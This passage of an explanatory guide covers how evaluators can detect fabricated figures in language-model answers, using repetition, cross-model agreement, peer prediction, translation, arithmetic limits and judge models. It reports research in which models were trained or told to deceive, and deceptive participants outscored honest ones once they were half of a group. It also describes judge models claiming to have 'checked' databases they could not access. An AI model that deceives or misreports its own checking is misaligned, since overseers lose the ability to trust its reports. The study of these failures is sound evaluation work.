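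That limit is useful only if the rate carries over to real questions. If the model states a figure for 60% of the real questions whose answers it has not learned, k could be as high as 150 and the number of fabricated figures as high as 90. There is reason to expect a difference, since a model may decline to answer when a castle's name is unfamiliar but give a figure for a famous castle with no published attendance because its training data covered so much else about the place.

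Madiraju removed a fact needed to answer each question and recorded how often models answered anyway. The rate can vary widely with the kind of question. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, answered 22% of school arithmetic problems but only 2% of questions about encyclopedia passages.

He also added made-up statements to arithmetic problems that had no answer. Some statements gave a usable number, such as the price at which someone sold her goods, and others gave a useless detail, such as her birthplace. When the problem was about the same person, Gemma-4-26B gave an answer 49% of the time with the usable number and 23% with the useless detail. All four models answered more often with the usable number.

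Using a price from the question isn't fabrication, because a model can reasonably take the user's word for it, and Madiraju didn't instruct the models to reject such statements. Questions that state a price are therefore unsuitable as controls. A program classified the replies by their wording, and Madiraju checked only 40 by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain. The models also worked from supplied text, and rates may differ when models answer from memory. An evaluator who wants to use the control rate to draw conclusions about the real questions should at least match the controls to those questions in topic, wording and instructions.

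### Amounts that appeared after fine-tuning

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, published in September 2026, Li and Liu (2026) used a similar test on summaries. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which means they trained it further on specialised examples. One version trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing. Another also trained on financial questions and calculations, for about 3,500 examples in all. Each model then summarised 240 financial texts, and a program flagged statements it couldn't trace to the text. Li and Liu sorted the flagged statements by how hard they are to detect.

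| Level | Example | Before fine-tuning | After financial writing | After questions and calculations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 6.3% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: an amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.8% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: a claim about quantity without an amount | "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

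(The 6.3% follows from their count of 15 summaries out of 240, which they print as 5.4%. Their abstract gives 98% where their tables give 90.8%.)

Li and Liu call all of these hallucinations and describe the amounts as fabricated. But their label means only that the program couldn't trace a statement to the text, and the program was often wrong about that. It flagged the original model for an overt amount in 14 of the 40 summaries of real company filings that contained amounts. Li and Liu attribute these flags to amounts the model had copied correctly from the filings. The same error may have inflated the fine-tuned models' rates on those texts. At the third level, most of the original model's flagged statements were fair paraphrases, such as "remained stable". A reader who took that row as a fabrication rate would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model more reliable.

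An amount that isn't in the text could also be a true figure about the company from the model's training data. Including it in a summary is still a fault, because the reader expects a summary to report only what is in the text, but the amount isn't fabricated.

The evidence is much stronger for the 120 texts that contained no amounts, because the program could not mistake a copied amount for an invented one there. The original model added a currency amount when summarizing one of these texts. The version trained on financial writing did so for 116, and the version with calculations for 108.

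The same amounts also kept recurring. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of summaries by the first fine-tuned model, and "USD 1011 million" in 50% of those by the second. The original model never produced either. Unrelated companies are very unlikely to share a figure that often, so neither the texts nor knowledge of the companies can explain the repetition. Li and Liu suggest that the models had memorised stock phrases during fine-tuning. A figure recalled as part of a stock phrase, rather than as a fact about the company, would fit the definition of fabrication.

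This supports calling the recurring amounts fabricated, but not every statement the program flagged. The rates come from one small model trained largely on synthetic examples, so they show what fine-tuning can do rather than how often financial models in general fabricate figures.

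## What repetition and agreement reveal without a reference

When no source covers a figure, an evaluator can still compare it with other answers from the same model, answers from different models, or answers to the same question in another language. Simple arithmetic can also rule a figure out. These tests are better at exposing wrong answers than at confirming right ones.

### Asking the same question ten times

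The simplest test takes four steps:

1. Ask the question ten times, each time in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
2. Keep the temperature above zero. At zero the model nearly always produces its single most likely answer, so ten identical replies would show very little.
3. Set aside refusals and non-committal answers, and count them separately.
4. Compute the median of the committed figures, their spread, and the share that lie within the tolerance of the median.

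Suppose the evaluator does this for the 1987 attendance of two invented castles, with a tolerance of 5%.

| | Castle A | Castle B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers, by size | 41,000; 41,200 (eight times); 42,000 | 18,000; 25,000; 30,000; 35,000; 40,000; 42,000; 50,000; 60,000; 85,000; 120,000 |
| Median | 41,200 | 41,000 |
| Range of the middle half | 41,200 to 41,200 | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Within 5% of the median | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

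The medians are almost the same, so an evaluator who reported only the median would miss the difference.

Most of the answers for castle B must be wrong, whatever its true attendance was. If the tolerance is t, two answers can both be correct only if the larger divided by the smaller is at most (1 + t) ÷ (1 − t). For a tolerance of 5%, that limit is about 1.105. Only 40,000 and 42,000 are that close together, so at least eight of the ten answers are wrong. This follows only if all ten replies answer the same question. If some give the number of paying adults and others the number of all visitors, more could be right.

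The scatter also suggests that the model has no settled memory of castle B's attendance. This is evidence that the model fabricated its answers, but not proof, because a model that made a fresh estimate each time would also give scattered answers. The scatter doesn't contradict the figure the evaluator first recorded, either. If that figure was 42,000, it may still be right.

The answers for castle A show only that the model strongly favours one number.

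### Why a remembered error is stable

A language model writes a number in pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of sequences that occurred often in the training text. Suppose a guidebook misprinted castle A's attendance as 41,200 and dozens of websites copied it. The model might then have a 95% chance of answering 41,200. If it were asked ten times, there would be a 91% chance of getting that wrong number at least nine times. With the same 95% chance per answer, the model would repeat 41,200 just as often if it were the true attendance.

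*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. It compares the model's most likely answer with 15 random samples, and uses the term when that answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing. A method that looks only for variation between samples can't catch such an error. A widely published guess, such as the old estimate of what heroin addicts stole, could produce one in any model trained on enough newspaper text.

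Stability doesn't rule out fabrication either, since Li and Liu's fine-tuned models kept repeating the same invented amounts for unrelated companies.

### How well consistency predicts error

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, measured how often consistent answers are right. They took 1,000 questions from each of six question sets and had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer each question once, then 15 more times. From these answers they computed several scores between 0 and 1, including:

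- Exact match rate: the share of the 15 repeats that are identical to the first answer.
- Non-contradiction probability: a second language model estimates how likely each repeat is to contradict the first answer, and the score is one minus the average of these estimates.
- Normalised semantic negentropy: a program groups all 16 answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the score is 1 − H ÷ log 16, where H is the sum of −p × log p over all groups. It is 1 if all the answers mean the same thing and 0 if no two do.

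For numbers, the evaluator can group answers that are within the tolerance of each other. With ten answers, log 10 replaces log 16. Castle A then scores 1 and castle B scores 0.06.

On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Gemini got 28% right. Among the answers that scored above 0.6 on the best consistency measure, 63% were right. Filtering by consistency more than doubled accuracy, but over a third of the answers that passed were wrong.

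Bouchard and Chauhan also chose the threshold for each score that best balanced the two percentages in this table. The table gives Gemini's results for the best consistency score on four of the sets.

| Question set | Subject | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that were accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 86% | 91% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 64% | 54% |
| NQ-Open | Facts | 51% | 64% |
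| PopQA | Facts | 43% | 69% |

On the factual sets, which are closer to the evaluator's problem, about half the accepted answers were wrong. Both models are several years old, and none of the six sets focuses on remembered statistics, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. Bouchard and Chauhan also set the thresholds using answers they had already graded, so an evaluator who copies the method needs some reference values.

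In the invented example, the evaluator can check how well stability predicts correctness on the 70 figures that have reference values. Suppose repetition gives stable answers for 36 of the 42 confirmed figures and 14 of the 28 contradicted ones. Then 36 of the 50 stable figures (72%) are confirmed, compared with 6 of the 20 unstable ones (30%). Since 60% of all 70 figures are confirmed, knowing that a figure is stable raises its chance of being confirmed by only 12 percentage points. The evaluator also can't assume that 72% of the stable unresolved figures are right, because stability may be weaker evidence of correctness for obscure facts than for well-documented ones.

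### Agreement between models

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a single misprint can lead several models to the same wrong number. Asking several models is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if their errors were independent, in which case two models would rarely give the same wrong number.

Studies of other kinds of question show that models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a multiple-choice test and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

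Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though no public information links the two. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make the errors more independent.

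Some of this agreement could be chance, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. That doesn't apply to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

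Agreement on an open numerical question is more informative about whether the answers share an origin. Two models that each made up an attendance figure would be unlikely to both give 41,200, so a match on such a specific number suggests a common origin, which may be a ticket record, a misprint, or one model's output in the other's training data. Agreement on a round number such as 40,000 is weaker evidence, because two guesses could easily coincide there.

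Disagreement is easier to interpret. If three models answer 41,200, 30,000 and 85,000, at least two of them are wrong.

### Peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, propose a way to get more out of several models' answers than a vote does. Their method, peer prediction, scores a model by how much its answer helps to predict what the other models answered. It works as follows:

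1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, called the expert, computes how probable participant t's answer is, given only the question.
3. The expert reads participant s's answer and computes the probability of t's answer again.
4. Participant s gains points if the probability rose and loses points if it fell.
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants and every expert.

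If A is an answer and P is the probability that expert j computes, the score of participant s is

S(s) = Σ over t and j of [log P(A of t, given A of s) − log P(A of t)]

Suppose the expert first gives another participant's answer a probability of 2%, then raises it to 20% after reading participant s's answer. Participant s gains log(0.20 ÷ 0.02), or about 2.3 points using natural logarithms. If the probability fell from 2% to 1% instead, s would lose about 0.7 points.

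This is meant to reward more than agreement with the majority. Someone who understands a hard problem can often foresee others' mistakes, but someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the correct solution. A well-informed answer should therefore help the expert predict poor answers as well as good ones.

Qiu and colleagues prove that participants have no incentive to lie as long as the other participants and the experts are honest. The proof assumes that they all share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and also prove an approximate version of the result for large groups whose beliefs differ but come from the same population. Neither result covers participants who collude.

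They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, using the known answers only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model.

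In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran two copies of a model, one told to answer honestly and the other to deceive. The honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on which models served as expert and participants. Small experts often did well, and the method generally detected deception better when the participants were larger relative to the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on the participants' answers.

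The results for factual questions are less encouraging. The table shows the correlation between a model's average peer-prediction score in a subject and its accuracy there.

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. For single answers, the correlation between score and correctness was at most 0.19, and it was negative when the expert had 3 or 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones.

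The theory also concerns honesty, and an honest participant can be wrong. Honest participants that have all learned the same misprint will report it and predict one another's answers well. The method can fail when too many participants deceive. In one test with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half of the group, although a smaller expert did better.

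The tests used answers of 300 to 1,000 words that included the model's reasoning, and the reasoning contributed most of the score. A bare numerical answer such as "41,200" gives the expert far less to assess. Even when the method works, it only ranks the participants and does not show whether the best of them is right.

### Asking in another language

A true figure doesn't change with the language of the question, so an evaluator can translate the question and compare the answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, did this for deaths in airstrikes. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. For each airstrike, they gave ChatGPT the attacker, date and place, and asked how many people had died.

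GPT-3.5 translated each question, answered it 50 times in each of the conflict's two languages, and translated its answers back into English. Steinert and Kazenwadel started a new conversation for each step and set the temperature to 0.6 for the answers. They coded the answers by hand, and native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

| Conflict | Language of the attacker | Language of the targeted group | Gap in estimated deaths | Evasive answers |
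|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli–Palestinian | Hebrew | Arabic | 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew | 50 in Hebrew, 7 in Arabic |
| Turkish–Kurdish | Turkish | Kurdish | 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish | 52 in Turkish, 0 in Kurdish |

They divided each difference by the average of the two estimates, so estimates of 83 deaths in one language and 117 in the other differ by 34%, although 83 is 29% below 117.

They called an answer evasive if it denied the airstrike or described a different event. For example, many Turkish answers described 13 Turks whom the Kurdish militant group PKK had killed in a cave in 2021. Counting evasive answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50%. That makes sense for a denial, which implies zero deaths, but an answer about a different event is a scoping error and gives no information about deaths in the airstrike.

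The gap shows that the answers can't all be right, but not which are wrong. The lower estimates could be wrong if the attacker's press plays down deaths, so Steinert and Kazenwadel searched Arabic news reports from the day of each airstrike and the three days after. Those reports matched the database. The model's figures in both Hebrew and Arabic were well above them, so the higher Arabic answers were further from the published figures than the Hebrew ones. The authors think the model attached death tolls from better-known attacks, or running totals, to the airstrikes in the questions.

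GPT-3.5 is now outdated. A smaller check of GPT-4 on ten airstrikes from each conflict showed gaps in the same direction. GPT-4 gave fewer evasive answers but also fewer exact figures.

Afolabi and colleagues show how language affects newer models. They wrote questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US, and put each one in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, in the two languages where accuracy differed most.

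| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 8.9 points |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 21.7 points |
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 23.6 points |

One question was about the age range of the women interviewed in a national health survey. All eight models gave the correct range, 15 to 49, in English, but only four did in Yorùbá. But GPT-5.6 got more of the Nigerian questions right in Igbo (31%) than in English (28%), although with 100 questions that difference may be chance.

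The drop is smallest for Nigeria because the models got most of those questions wrong in English too. Similar accuracy in two languages may therefore mean that a model is unreliable in both. Letting the models reply in English to questions in the other languages changed their average accuracy by less than two points, so difficulty expressing answers in those languages explains little of the drop.

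Suppose the evaluator in the invented example asks the 70 unresolved questions again in a second language, and 25 of the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the allowed ratio of 1.105. At least one answer in each of these 25 pairs is wrong, but the wrong answers could all be new ones. The evaluator therefore can't change any of the 70 recorded answers from unresolved to contradicted, but now knows which 25 to investigate first. The same reasoning applies to rewording a question in one language, if the new wording asks for the same quantity.

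### Totals, limits and units

As Singer's limit on thefts by addicts showed, arithmetic can contradict a figure even when no reliable source gives the true one. An evaluator can use totals, population limits and units in the same way:

- **Totals.** A model says that a castle admitted 41,200 people in 1987. The operator's annual report gives no figure for the castle, but it says that all five of the operator's castles together admitted 38,000. One castle can't have admitted more than all five.
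- **Population limits.** A model says that 1,300 residents of a town were over 90 at the last census, when the census counted 1,100 residents over 80. Everyone over 90 is also over 80, so the figure is too high.
- **Units.** A model says that a country spends $800 a year per person on health. Official sources give total spending of $40 billion and a population of 5 million, which makes $8,000 per person. The model's figure is too low by a factor of ten, probably because of a misplaced zero.

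In each case the evaluator can mark the figure as contradicted, because the limit comes from a reliable source. If the limit comes only from the model's other answers, the evaluator learns less. Suppose a model gives a yearly total of 41,200 and then twelve monthly figures that add up to 63,500. At least one of the thirteen numbers must be wrong, but the yearly total may be right.

The evaluator has to check that the two figures being compared measure the same thing. A town of 4,000 people can have a castle with 41,200 visitors, since most visitors come from elsewhere and some come twice. Rounding also causes small differences. If each of twelve monthly figures is correct to the nearest hundred, their sum can differ from the true total by up to 600.

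Falling within a limit is weak evidence that a figure is correct. If all five castles together had admitted 200,000 people, a figure of 41,200 for one of them would be possible, but so would 20,000 or 90,000.

Such limits bias the results because they can add wrong figures to the checked group but not right ones. Suppose they contradict 6 of the 70 unresolved figures in the invented example. Contradicted figures rise from 28 to 34 and coverage rises from 50% to 54%, but the confirmed share of checked figures falls from 60% (42 of 70) to 55% (42 of 76). The evaluator should therefore report these contradictions separately.

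### Digit patterns

In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Auditors use the law to look for invented entries in accounts, and an evaluator might hope to find invented figures in a model's answers the same way.

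Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in a large body of training text closely follow this pattern. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with over 1,000 examples of each. They chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers, so any excess of small digits had to come from the models. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral 7B's answers, compared with 10% in the correct answers. The skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of its incorrect answers.

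To test whether this preference causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of a model's internal units that most favoured the digit 1. Depending on the model and the task, this corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers. It also made other answers wrong, so overall accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 points. This is some evidence that the preference contributes to errors. Shao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the preference. They tested only calculation, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and models may behave differently when they recall facts.

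A digit test is weak evidence about any single answer, because true figures often begin with 1 too. Suppose 30% of a model's figures are fabricated, and 40% of the fabricated figures and 30% of the others begin with 1. If a figure begins with 1, the probability that it is fabricated rises only from 30% to about 36%.

The test is more useful for a large group of figures. If the 70 unresolved figures followed Benford's law, about 21 would begin with 1, and a count of 35 would be hard to explain by chance. But the law fits best when numbers range over several powers of ten. Most fertility rates lie between 1 and 7, so they can depart from the law even when every figure is correct. A model that has learned the digit pattern of its training text may also invent figures that follow the law closely enough to pass the test.

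## How far judge models and databases can do the checking

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose some wrong figures but can't confirm that a figure is right, and checking hundreds of figures by hand is slow. Many evaluators therefore leave much of the checking to a judge model or a database. A judge model's reliability depends largely on what the evaluator gives it to compare the answer with.

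### With a reference, with search results, with neither

A judge model that has the reference value only needs to compare two numbers, so it seldom accepts a wrong answer. However, it may reject a right answer that is missing from the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

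The judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that grading became much less reliable, because the judges relied on knowledge from training. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. The swapped answers were names, not figures, but a judge that has learned a guidebook's misprint of 41,200 might likewise accept it when the reference value is 38,000.

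Search results can help a judge make up for an incomplete reference, but it has to find a figure for the same quantity, population and year, then choose which source to rely on. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found 26 cases where the reference-based label was "incorrect" but human annotators considered the answer factually correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. But a judge that reads web pages can repeat their errors or take a figure for the wrong year.

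Without a reference or search results, the judge can rely only on its memory. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a tendency among judge models to confirm answers, which makes them better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. The judge that Han and colleagues tested, however, was more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will err in a particular direction.

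*Do Before You Judge* also had judges answer the question themselves and use their own answer as the reference. On one academic test, judges that answered correctly became very good at spotting wrong answers, with F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.97, but those that were confident in a wrong answer penalised correct ones.

### Matching first, then a judge

A match with the reference is rarely a mistake, so a program can accept the matches and leave the other answers to a judge model. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades search questions this way, counting exact matches as correct and sending only the misses to GPT-5.6 Luna, which may recognise a right answer in different words. For figures, the program can extract the number and unit and apply the tolerance, so only the replies it can't read need to go to the judge.

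*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* switched to a tiered procedure after the text-matching grader described earlier made too many mistakes. Its test set had 100 factual questions with known answers and 100 built to have none. A program checked replies to questions with a clear answer, such as a country's capital, and a judge model classified replies to open-ended ones. A human reviewer then labelled 80 randomly chosen items and agreed with the automatic grade on 75 (93.8%). The automatic grader was too generous on two of the other five and too strict on three.

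This agreement is good evidence that the procedure applies the paper's labels much as a person would. The sample is small, though, and the 95% interval for the agreement runs from about 86% to 97%. The reviewer was one of the paper's authors. The judge, Qwen3 4B, was also one of the four models tested, so it graded some of its own answers.

The agreement also doesn't show that the judge can determine whether an unresolved figure is true. The test's designers knew which questions had answers, so the grader mostly had to check whether a reply gave the known answer or declined. A reviewer and a judge model may both rate a claim that a castle admitted 41,200 people as plausible even though the figure is false.

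The same paper tested ways to choose which answers to check when there isn't time to check them all. One method checked the longest answers first, because invented answers tended to be wordy. Another used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens and is high when the model is uncertain. Any answer found to be fabricated was replaced with a refusal. Without any checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable.

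| How the answers to check were chosen | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with cited sources looked up | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy beat length by 2.5 to 3.9 points. That margin is smaller than the 6% of items on which the reviewer and the grader disagreed, although grading errors that affect both methods equally would cancel out. Entropy failed on citations because it was low even when the models invented them. It would probably miss a memorized misprint for the same reason. Evaluators also need the model's token probabilities, which many providers don't supply.

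Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. The paper proves that a second judge that sees only what the first one passes on has no more information than the first. The proof doesn't apply to a second judge that rereads the original answer or looks up the sources.

### When a source's statistics are impossible

A judge that searches will often find sources that disagree. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how six models weigh such sources. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity (a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease). The model then gave a single estimate of its own.

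Pradhan and Goley varied how one of the sources supported its figure. They measured that source's influence as (y − c) ÷ (a − c), where a is the source's figure, c is the average of the other sources' figures and y is the model's estimate. If the other figures average 82%, the source's figure is 49% and the model answers 60%, the influence is 0.67. The influence is 0 when the model's estimate matches the average of the other figures and 1 when it matches the source's figure.

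In some chats the source only described a sound method, and in others it added valid or impossible statistics. For customer retention, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on a sample of 2,400. A correct interval for that sample would be about 3.5 points across, nearly 60 times as wide. The impossible statistics should have made the source less credible, but when no other source agreed with it, they raised its influence about 74% as much as valid statistics did.

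When given only a claim to review, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but none identified an impossible p-value in the advertising scenario more than 23% of the time. They criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a judge's criticism is not by itself evidence of a flaw. In the chats about customer retention, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway.

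Pradhan and Goley then tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics. One asked for a general consistency check, and another listed the exact checks to make, including the width of the interval. The table shows how much the source's influence changed for three of the models.

| Model and prompt | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, general check | −0.24 | −0.05 |
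| Claude Opus 4.5, exact checks | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general check | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exact checks | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, general check | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4, exact checks | −0.22 | −0.04 |

The paper concludes that the prompts made the models more sceptical of everything rather than more discerning. Two results make that seem too harsh. With the general check, Opus 4.5 reduced its trust in impossible statistics almost five times as much as its trust in valid ones, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the exact checks. But the exact checks helped the other three models little or not at all, and an evaluator seldom knows in advance which flaw to name.

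The experiment measured how models combine estimates, not how they grade answers, and it always used four sources. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't rely on a judge model to detect impossible statistics in its search results. A short program can check the width of an interval more reliably.

### Producing a fact and verifying it

Recognising a true figure is usually easier than producing it, so a judge without a reference might still be useful. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured this "generation-verification gap" on closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked each model for the fact, then asked it to judge the true value and an altered one in separate queries. They altered index prices by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to 10 points.

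| Model | Gave the right answer | Accepted the true value | Rejected the altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

The comparison makes verification look better than it is, because guessing is right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never on lottery numbers. GPT-5.4's average of 73% on verification is only 23 points above chance. The gap between the two tasks was widest for facts with a moderate amount written about them. Models did poorly at both tasks on the most obscure facts and well at both on the best documented ones.

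No model refused to verify a fact, although some refused to produce facts they were unlikely to have learned. GPT-5.4 Nano refused most questions about the less documented facts and answered the rest incorrectly, yet it gave verdicts on those same facts. The Gemini models often wrote that they had "checked" a database, although as far as Davidson and colleagues know, these models had no web search. In one reasoning trace about a 2002 lottery draw, the model wrote that it had no access to the records, assumed the statement matched them and accepted it. The queries called for a yes-or-no verdict, which may have discouraged refusals. An evaluator can add "cannot tell" as an option, but a verdict is not evidence that the judge model has any information about the figure.

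A judge model can still help choose between two candidate answers. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it judges two different scores, one of them right, and its verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. It accepts both about 10% of the time and neither about 18%.

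Judge models may also accept figures that have since been revised. Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on invented facts and then on updated versions of them. When asked for a fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify the old answer, they still accepted it as true. A judge without a reference might therefore approve both the first estimate of a country's growth and the revision that replaced it.

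More reasoning or a second judge may add little. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 accepted 90% of true values, up from 82%, but rejected 61% of altered ones, down from 64%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered index price in 3.0% of cases, 3.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the overall rate of wrong answers, even without knowing which verdicts are mistaken. The correction uses two properties of the judge:

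- Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags as wrong.
- Specificity is the share of right answers that it leaves unflagged.

Let θ be the true share of wrong answers and p the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of wrong answers that the judge catches and right answers that it flags by mistake, so

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

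θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for judge models.

Suppose a judge in the invented example flags 14 of the 70 unresolved figures, or 20%. If its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9, the corrected error rate is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14%, which is 10 figures. The judge would flag 8 of those 10 wrong figures and 6 of the 60 right ones, which gives the 14 flags. But the evaluator can't tell which 6 flags are mistaken, so all 70 figures stay unresolved.

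The correction matters most when the observed rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. With these values, the formula lowers an observed rate of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a rate of 20%.

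*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the judge does better than guessing. This requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. GPT-5.4 Nano's results in the table above correspond to a sensitivity of 0.29 and a specificity of 0.49, which add up to only 0.78. Estimates from a weak judge are also unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator, so halving the denominator makes the variance four times as large.

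A judge model that flags almost nothing may be missing failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught only about a fifth of known kinds of failure and flagged no conversations in one batch. The paper argues that, without independent human labels, a rate of zero from such a judge can't put an upper limit on the true failure rate.

### Why the judge's error rates are hard to know

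The evaluator needs reference values to measure a judge's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it flags) and specificity (the share of right answers it passes). In the invented example, the evaluator could hide the reference values for the 70 checked figures and have the judge grade those figures from memory. If the judge flags 22 of the 28 contradicted figures and passes 38 of the 42 confirmed ones, its sensitivity is 0.79 and its specificity is 0.90.

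These estimates are rough. A 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 0.78 to 0.96. At the lower end, the corrected rate for the unresolved figures would be below zero, which is impossible, and at the upper end it would be about 21%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had the same problem when it checked whether the items that models recommended were in a catalogue. For its film catalogue, the estimate of specificity depended on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

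A larger sample of checked figures would narrow the interval, but the judge may still perform differently on the unresolved figures. In the study of recommendations, the judge's error rate was 2.3% for the film catalogue and 21.8% for Amazon's. A judge that works from memory will probably do worse on figures that the evaluator couldn't find, because fewer people have written about them. If its sensitivity on those figures were 0.5, with the same specificity of 0.9, the corrected rate would be 25% instead of 14%, and the judge's verdicts on them wouldn't show which rate was right.

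Human labels can also make a judge look better than it is. In the recommendation study, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and according to the paper, this may have drawn labellers towards that verdict. An evaluator should hide the verdict until the label is final.

### Official statistics and chatbots

A database avoids many of these problems for official statistics because it can supply the published figure. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report that the general-purpose chatbots they tested without a database often gave reasonable-looking but incorrect figures.

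Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) quotes the details of a test in which the IMF team asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 economic growth from 2018 to 2025, as given in the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.

| How they asked | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
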